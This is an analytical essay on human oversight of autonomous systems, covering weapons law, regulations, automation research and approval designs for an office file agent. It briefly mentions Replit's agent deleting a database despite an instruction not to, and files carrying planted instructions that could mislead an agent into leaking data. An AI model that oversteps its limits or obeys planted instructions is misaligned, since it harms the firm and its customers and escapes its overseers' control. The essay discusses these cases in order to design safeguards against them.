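Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues against relying mainly on a person to approve or abort each attack, which is how many campaigners and diplomats picture human control. Developers also exercise judgement when they choose the training data and design the operator's screen, as do commanders when they decide where, for how long and against what kinds of target a weapon may operate. Operators act last, are often tired, overloaded or too slow for the machine, and in some ways have the least control. A commander's limit on where a weapon may operate can therefore protect civilians better than a last-minute intervention.

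Before using a new weapon, states that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether it would be unlawful. They arguably can't do that for an AI-enabled weapon without examining how its developers built and trained it.

Much of the evidence on approval supports earlier control. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado trusted a badly designed classification rule. A narrower definition of an anti-radiation missile, written years earlier, might have done more to prevent the shootdown than another warning to be careful.

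The objection is that decisions about categories can't settle an individual case. Sari starts from the duty in the same protocol to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target under the law, and establishing which person or object is the target. When a weapon selects its own target, nobody can complete the last part until the weapon has found one. The operator therefore can't fully meet the duty when activating the weapon. She also can't finish weighing the expected harm to civilians, because that assessment requires a verified target.

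A commander might establish at noon, for example, that tanks of a certain type are lawful targets and that a valley is empty of civilians, but he can't yet know whether the vehicle a weapon finds there at 1:40 will be such a tank, or whether its crew will have surrendered.

Sari's argument shows that a person or a machine must check the particular case after activation, but not that a person must do it. He then examines how operators and machines could divide the work, including whether a machine may ever make a legal assessment. By his account, the ICRC is stricter and suggests that the operator must finish verifying before launch. If both Sari and the ICRC are right, a weapon that finds its own targets can hardly comply.

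The value of a final human check depends on what the operator can see. Suppose tests show that 97 of every 100 vehicles matching a weapon's target profile are military. The commander can decide whether that error rate is acceptable, but neither the commander nor an operator who sees only the match on her screen can tell which three are not military. If the operator has live video and sees children climbing out of a vehicle, she can stop the attack, using information that wasn't available when the mission was planned. *Embedded Human Judgment* itself keeps the operator as a final safeguard. The danger is that someone could count the earlier decisions as sufficient human judgement and remove the operator, which the words "appropriate levels" don't clearly prevent.

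### What the rules leave open

Few of these instruments regulate who starts an action, although the UN's vehicle Regulation 171 distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver starts from those the system starts. None of them sets a minimum time for a human decision, though the American five-second proposal would set one for weapons. They mostly let the designer decide what the system does when the human doesn't respond. The exceptions are the Pentagon's limits on time and area and the takeover rules for cars in Regulation 157.

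These laws almost entirely exclude the file agent. Clearing a shared drive isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, and deleting old drawings isn't a decision about a person. Other laws may penalise the firm for losing contracts or personal data it had to keep, but they don't specify whether the office manager must approve a deletion or how much time she must be given to object.

| Instrument | Who initiates? | Is a yes needed? | Who can override? | What must people know? | Delay or interrupt? |
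|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | No rule | Two people for remote biometric matches, otherwise no | The human overseer | The system's limits and how to read its output | Stop button, no minimum time |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No rule | A human must take a real part, with exceptions | A human reviewer, under two of the exceptions | The person affected gets an explanation | No pause during a review |
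| Directive 3000.09 | Who selects the target sets the category | Not for each attack | The supervisor, in supervised systems | Clear controls and the system's status | Must end the attack or ask again outside its limits |
| UN weapons talks | Draft definition covers weapons that select targets | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Only authorised people may send orders | No, automated checks decide | The broker's limits block orders | Immediate trade reports for surveillance staff | Checks before each order, no express stop button |
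| ISO/IEC TS 8200 (voluntary) | No rule | No rule | A person or another external agent | The system's observable states | Planned transfer of control, no set time |
| NIST concept paper (no duties) | Would link actions to the person behind them | Asks how to tie approvals to requests | Would limit each agent's authority | Would keep reliable logs | Not a main topic |

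## Which arrangement suits which action?

The law sets few limits on how much the design firm may let its file agent do alone. Research on automation offers some guidance, because it shows how people's performance changes as machines take over more of a task.

### What more automation does to people

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They used the four stages defined by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, and counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage, took over a later stage, or covered more stages. For each outcome they averaged a rank correlation across the experiments, which is 1 if the outcome always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no trend.

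| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

Wickens and his colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The workload result is uncertain because people reported less work in six experiments, more in two and no difference in four.

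The losses grew most when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this shift, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but the −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments, both by members of the same team. All these figures measure how consistently performance changed, not by how much. Only three of the 18 experiments used experts.

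For the file agent, the boundary is between listing files that look stale and proposing which to delete. Onnasch and her colleagues advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from a failure is a serious concern. They found no safe middle level, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested these predictions on licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. They compared a manual condition with three degrees of automation in a computerised system that helped the crews through their procedures. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with automation, but neither their workload nor their handling of failures changed as the model predicts. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems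 differ in kind from simple ones, so results from one can't be used to predict performance in the other.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The failure was a valve that didn't close, while the procedure system itself kept working.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important, not what their values were.
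- The crews' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.
- With eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed real differences.
- It didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test for a trade-off.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion. In 2024 they also argued that many real failures begin in equipment that the automation depends on, as with the 737 MAX's sensor. That is a fair point about accidents, though on the MAX the bad reading made the automation itself act wrongly. The simulator study is reassuring about experts with a reliable assistant, but it is much weaker evidence about a person whose assistant proposes the wrong deletion. The evidence is mixed even for nuclear procedures. Tao (2021) found that highly automated emergency procedures produced good performance and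 lowered workload but reduced operators' awareness.

The office manager, who checks the agent between other jobs, is probably more like the students tested in most of the 18 experiments than like a licensed reactor crew.

### Severity, reversibility, time, accuracy and numbers

Five factors bear on the choice of arrangement.

| Factor | Favours asking a person first | Favours letting the system act |
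|---|---|---|
| Severity | A mistake could lose the firm a client | A mistake wastes a minute |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the action | Someone will notice a mistake in time to undo it |
| Time available | The action can wait | Waiting does harm before anyone could answer |
| Relative accuracy | The person knows something that the system doesn't | The system is right more often on the same information |
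| Number of requests | A few a month | Hundreds a day |

Drastic actions call for a person's decision, but some dangers develop faster than anyone can respond. The usual solution is to let the system take a mild action by itself and reserve the drastic one for a person. If somebody starts copying the firm's files at three in the morning, the agent could suspend that account at once but shouldn't delete anything.

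Accuracy and severity conflict when the party that makes fewer mistakes makes worse ones. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions the agent makes 5 mistakes that cost 10,000 each and the manager makes 30 that cost 100 each. The agent is more accurate, at 99.5 per cent against 97, but its mistakes cost 50,000 in total, while the manager's cost 3,000.

The most common conflict is probably between the severity of requests and their number. Suppose the agent makes 200 requests a day, of which ten risk a loss of 10,000 each and the rest a loss of 10 each, and one in a hundred of each kind is bad. If the manager reviews all 200 and catches 15 per cent of the bad ones, the firm loses about 866 a day. If she reviews only the ten serious requests and catches 80 per cent of the bad ones, it loses 219. Her checking may not improve when she has fewer requests, and in Yan's experiment it didn't. But even if she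 still caught only 15 per cent, the firm would lose 869 a day, about 3 more than if she reviewed all 200.

A designer can change some of these factors more than others. The task determines how severe losing a contract would be, but the firm can make deletion reversible by paying to keep copies.

### Three actions, five questions

Suppose the firm also connects the agent to its email and to its client portal's production database, the live one that staff and customers use. The table gives one reasonable set of answers for three actions.

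| Question | Read a project file | Email a customer | Delete the production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who initiates the action? | The agent, when a task needs it | The manager, or a customer's message that prompts a draft | A named person |
| Does it need a yes? | No | Yes, to the final text; on silence it stays in drafts | Yes, from two people; on silence the request lapses after a day |
| Who can override? | The contractor, who bars the personnel folder | The manager, by editing or refusing; a rule blocks unknown addresses | Either approver can refuse, and nobody can force it alone |
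| What does the operator know? | A log of files read | Text, recipients, attachments, and any price or date the agent couldn't confirm | The database's name, the programs still using it, and the last backup that someone successfully restored |
| Can anyone delay or interrupt it? | Yes, by withdrawing access | Yes, for ten minutes after approval | Yes, for 14 days while it is disconnected but intact |

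**Reading a file.** The agent can start without an order or approval, because it may open hundreds of files a day and reading doesn't change them. If a client's confidentiality agreement covered the files, the firm should let the agent open them only for a job the manager has assigned, and only after she has approved its access for that client. The contractor has barred the agent from the personnel folder, so a persuasive message can't get the agent to open it. If the manager took over staff matters, she would need the right to lift the bar for a particular task.

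A log of the files the agent reads is enough as long as reading them has no immediate consequences. If a file came from outside the firm and might contain planted instructions, the manager should see its name beside any email the agent drafts after reading it. Withdrawing access afterwards is enough only if the agent can't send anything out by itself. If it can, a confidential file might leave the firm before anyone intervenes, so the firm needs to block access in advance.

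**Emailing a customer.** The agent can draft a reply when a customer writes, because a draft does no harm. If most incoming messages were advertisements, it should wait for the manager to ask. The manager approves the final text because nobody can reliably recall a sent email, and because the Virginia Tech students most wanted a say at that point. If each approval takes 30 seconds, ten emails take five minutes and 300 take two and a half hours. For 300 routine appointment reminders, she should approve the template once and check a sample.

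The block on unknown addresses guards against an agent misled by a planted instruction. A firm that wrote to new customers every day would have to let the manager add addresses herself. The agent marks unconfirmed prices and dates because readers can miss a guess in a fluent sentence, but the firm could drop the marks if software copied every figure from the current price list. The ten-minute hold gives the manager time to change her mind. If a customer needed an answer by noon and she was out, the agent could send an acknowledgement she had approved in advance.

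**Deleting the production database.** A person must name the database, so the choice of action stays on the human side of the boundary that Onnasch and her colleagues identified. The agent could delete a test copy without being asked if software rebuilt that copy every night. Requiring two approvals is practical because the firm might make such a request only twice a year. If the second approver always copied the first, the second approval would add little, and the firm would do better to give that person a separate task, such as restoring the backup.

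Nobody can force the deletion alone, since an attacker might control one account. The exception would be a court order to erase the data by a fixed date, in which case a refused or unanswered request would have to go to the director. The approvers need to know whether the backup has been test-restored, because an untested copy may be useless. If the same account could delete both the database and its backup, the approvers should treat the action as irreversible. Disconnecting the database first gives any users who were overlooked a chance to complain while the data still exist. If the database were leaking customers' details, the agent should disconnect it immediately without approval, but deletion could still wait.

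All the limits on this last action have to be permissions that the database enforces, since an instruction alone didn't stop Replit's agent.

### Fixed roles and changing authority

K. J. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), classify arrangements by the role left to the user:

1. As an *operator*, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
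2. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an *approver*, the user answers only when the agent is stuck or reaches a step that needs permission.
5. As an *observer*, the user watches and can stop the agent.

They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a firm may keep a very capable agent at the first level. In their terms, the manager is roughly an observer when the agent reads files and an approver when it sends email. The person who orders the database deleted is an operator. These roles are easier to grasp than ten levels of automation, but the term "approver" doesn't specify what the approval request shows the manager or what happens if she doesn't answer.

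Everyone can learn a fixed role. Ruff and Calhoun found that people made errors when they forgot which setting was in force, and a role that changes every week makes such errors more likely. But a fixed role doesn't change with experience. If the agent has archived 5,000 files without a complaint, asking about the next one probably wastes the manager's time.

People tend to loosen their supervision anyway. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 participants, mostly computer science students, inspected AI answers about seven videos. After each video, they chose whether they would reject the AI's help with a similar task, use it and check, or delegate fully. They chose checking in 59 per cent of cases and full delegation in 12 per cent. The odds of a more permissive choice rose by about 22 per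 cent with each successive task, even after adjusting for participants' stated trust in the system. The true increase could be as small as 2 per cent, and the choices were stated intentions. Still, the result is a reason to write down the conditions for widening the system's authority instead of leaving them to habit.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets such conditions for each skill separately. An agent moves up a level only if there is evidence of its competence and a person records an authorisation. It moves down automatically when quality falls. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, likewise demotes an agent if its test results worsen, for example after a model upgrade. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that authority can also become inappropriate when the agent hasn't changed. For example, an agent's permission to delete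 a client's files becomes inappropriate if the client threatens to sue.

### A Bayesian rule for widening and narrowing

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) represents an AI's authority as a number between 0 and 1. At 0, an organisation follows its own tested method, and at 1 it follows the AI. In between, it takes a weighted average of the two. For example, if the AI recommends putting 80 per cent of a fund into shares and the tested method recommends 40 per cent, the organisation puts in 50 per cent when the AI's authority is 0.25.

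The organisation keeps a set of beliefs about hidden conditions, such as whether the market is calm or in crisis. Each period it first predicts those conditions from its previous beliefs and the usual chance of a change. It then combines the prediction π with the AI's probabilities *q* by Bayes' rule:

new belief in state *i* = *q*(*i*) × π(*i*) / Σ *q*(*j*) × π(*j*),

where the sum runs over all states *j*. Suppose yesterday's belief in a crisis was 10 per cent and today's prediction is 12.5 per cent. If the AI puts the probability of a crisis at 70 per cent, the new belief is

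0.7 × 0.125 / (0.7 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.875) = 0.25.

Dixon then calculates *Belief-at-Risk* as *H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*. *H* measures how uncertain the beliefs are, from 0 to 1, *D* measures how far they have just moved, and *C* is the expected loss. If the loss is 100 in a crisis and zero in calm, today's *H*, *D* and *C* are about 0.81, 0.09 and 25, so Belief-at-Risk is about 22. If the believed probability of a crisis had stayed at 10 per cent, Belief-at-Risk would have been below 5. The policy chooses the weight that gives the best long-run value after several penalties, including one for Belief-at-Risk multiplied by the AI's weight. A higher Belief-at-Risk therefore normally narrows the AI's authority.

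The formula gives odd results when the organisation is almost certain. If it is 99 per cent sure of a crisis and its beliefs are steady, *H* is so small that Belief-at-Risk falls to about 8, even though the expected loss has nearly quadrupled. A separate penalty for operational risk may compensate for this, and Dixon says that other measures could replace Belief-at-Risk. The update also uses the AI's probabilities without adjustment, and the AI's track record affects the policy only through a separate reliability score.

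Dixon tested the policy in simulated trading against five simpler rules that had the same information, including a fixed weight and a threshold on the AI's stated confidence. Across 100 simulations of each scenario, the policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a rule that moved back towards the tested method did slightly better. But the score was the paper's own objective, which penalises delegation under risk. On risk-adjusted investment performance, the policy and the confidence threshold had the same average rank.

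A separate set of 500 simulations per scenario shows what the caution gained and lost.

| Average annual growth | Tested method alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad AI | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile AI that fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving AI | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect AI | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy avoided nearly all the damage from a failing AI, but so did ignoring the AI altogether. With a perfect AI, it captured a third of the available gain. Dixon also replayed the policy on historical market data with stored AI outputs, but left tests on live systems to future work.

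Blending suits a portfolio better than most of an agent's actions, because actions such as sending an email can't be done in part. Widening the file agent's authority would therefore require giving it more folders or replacing its consent rule with an exception rule.

### A clean record on easy cases

The main objection to earned authority is that a good record on easy cases is little evidence of how an agent will handle rare, severe ones. After *n* independent cases without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Under the earlier limit, an agent may go ahead unless someone objects if no more than about 0.5 per cent of its proposals are bad, when each bad one costs 10,000. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 600 cases without a mistake.

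Those 600 deletions could still be misleading. If 590 were of old video files and ten were of contracts, the record would be consistent with an error rate on contracts of up to 26 per cent. And if wrongly deleting a database cost 1,000,000, the agent would need about 60,000 clean database deletions, which would take 30,000 years at two a year.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts much of this. It recommends widening authority for one class of action at a time, using only evidence from that class, and permanently keeping a minimum of human approval. The agent's success with video would then not count as evidence for giving it more authority over contracts. Changing the model or its instructions also means reassessing its authority, so an agent whose vendor updates it every few months may never collect 600 relevant cases.

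*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a fixed ceiling that good performance can't raise. Below it, a claim that the agent is secure still needs outside support, such as an independent audit or a test that the agent can't run on itself. Tests can include hard cases that rarely come up in ordinary work, but only ones that somebody has thought of.

Rejected proposals are another source of evidence. If the manager rejects the agent's proposal to delete a contract, the firm learns of a mistake before it happens. For this reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against recording only the actions that went ahead. Giving the agent wider authority reduces this evidence, because nobody can reject a proposal the agent no longer has to make. Its record may then look clean only because nobody has looked in the archive, so the firm would need to keep checking a sample of its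 actions.

Automatic demotion works reasonably well for archiving, where early mistakes do little harm and someone can reverse them. It can't protect the production database, because the system would be demoted only after it had deleted the database.
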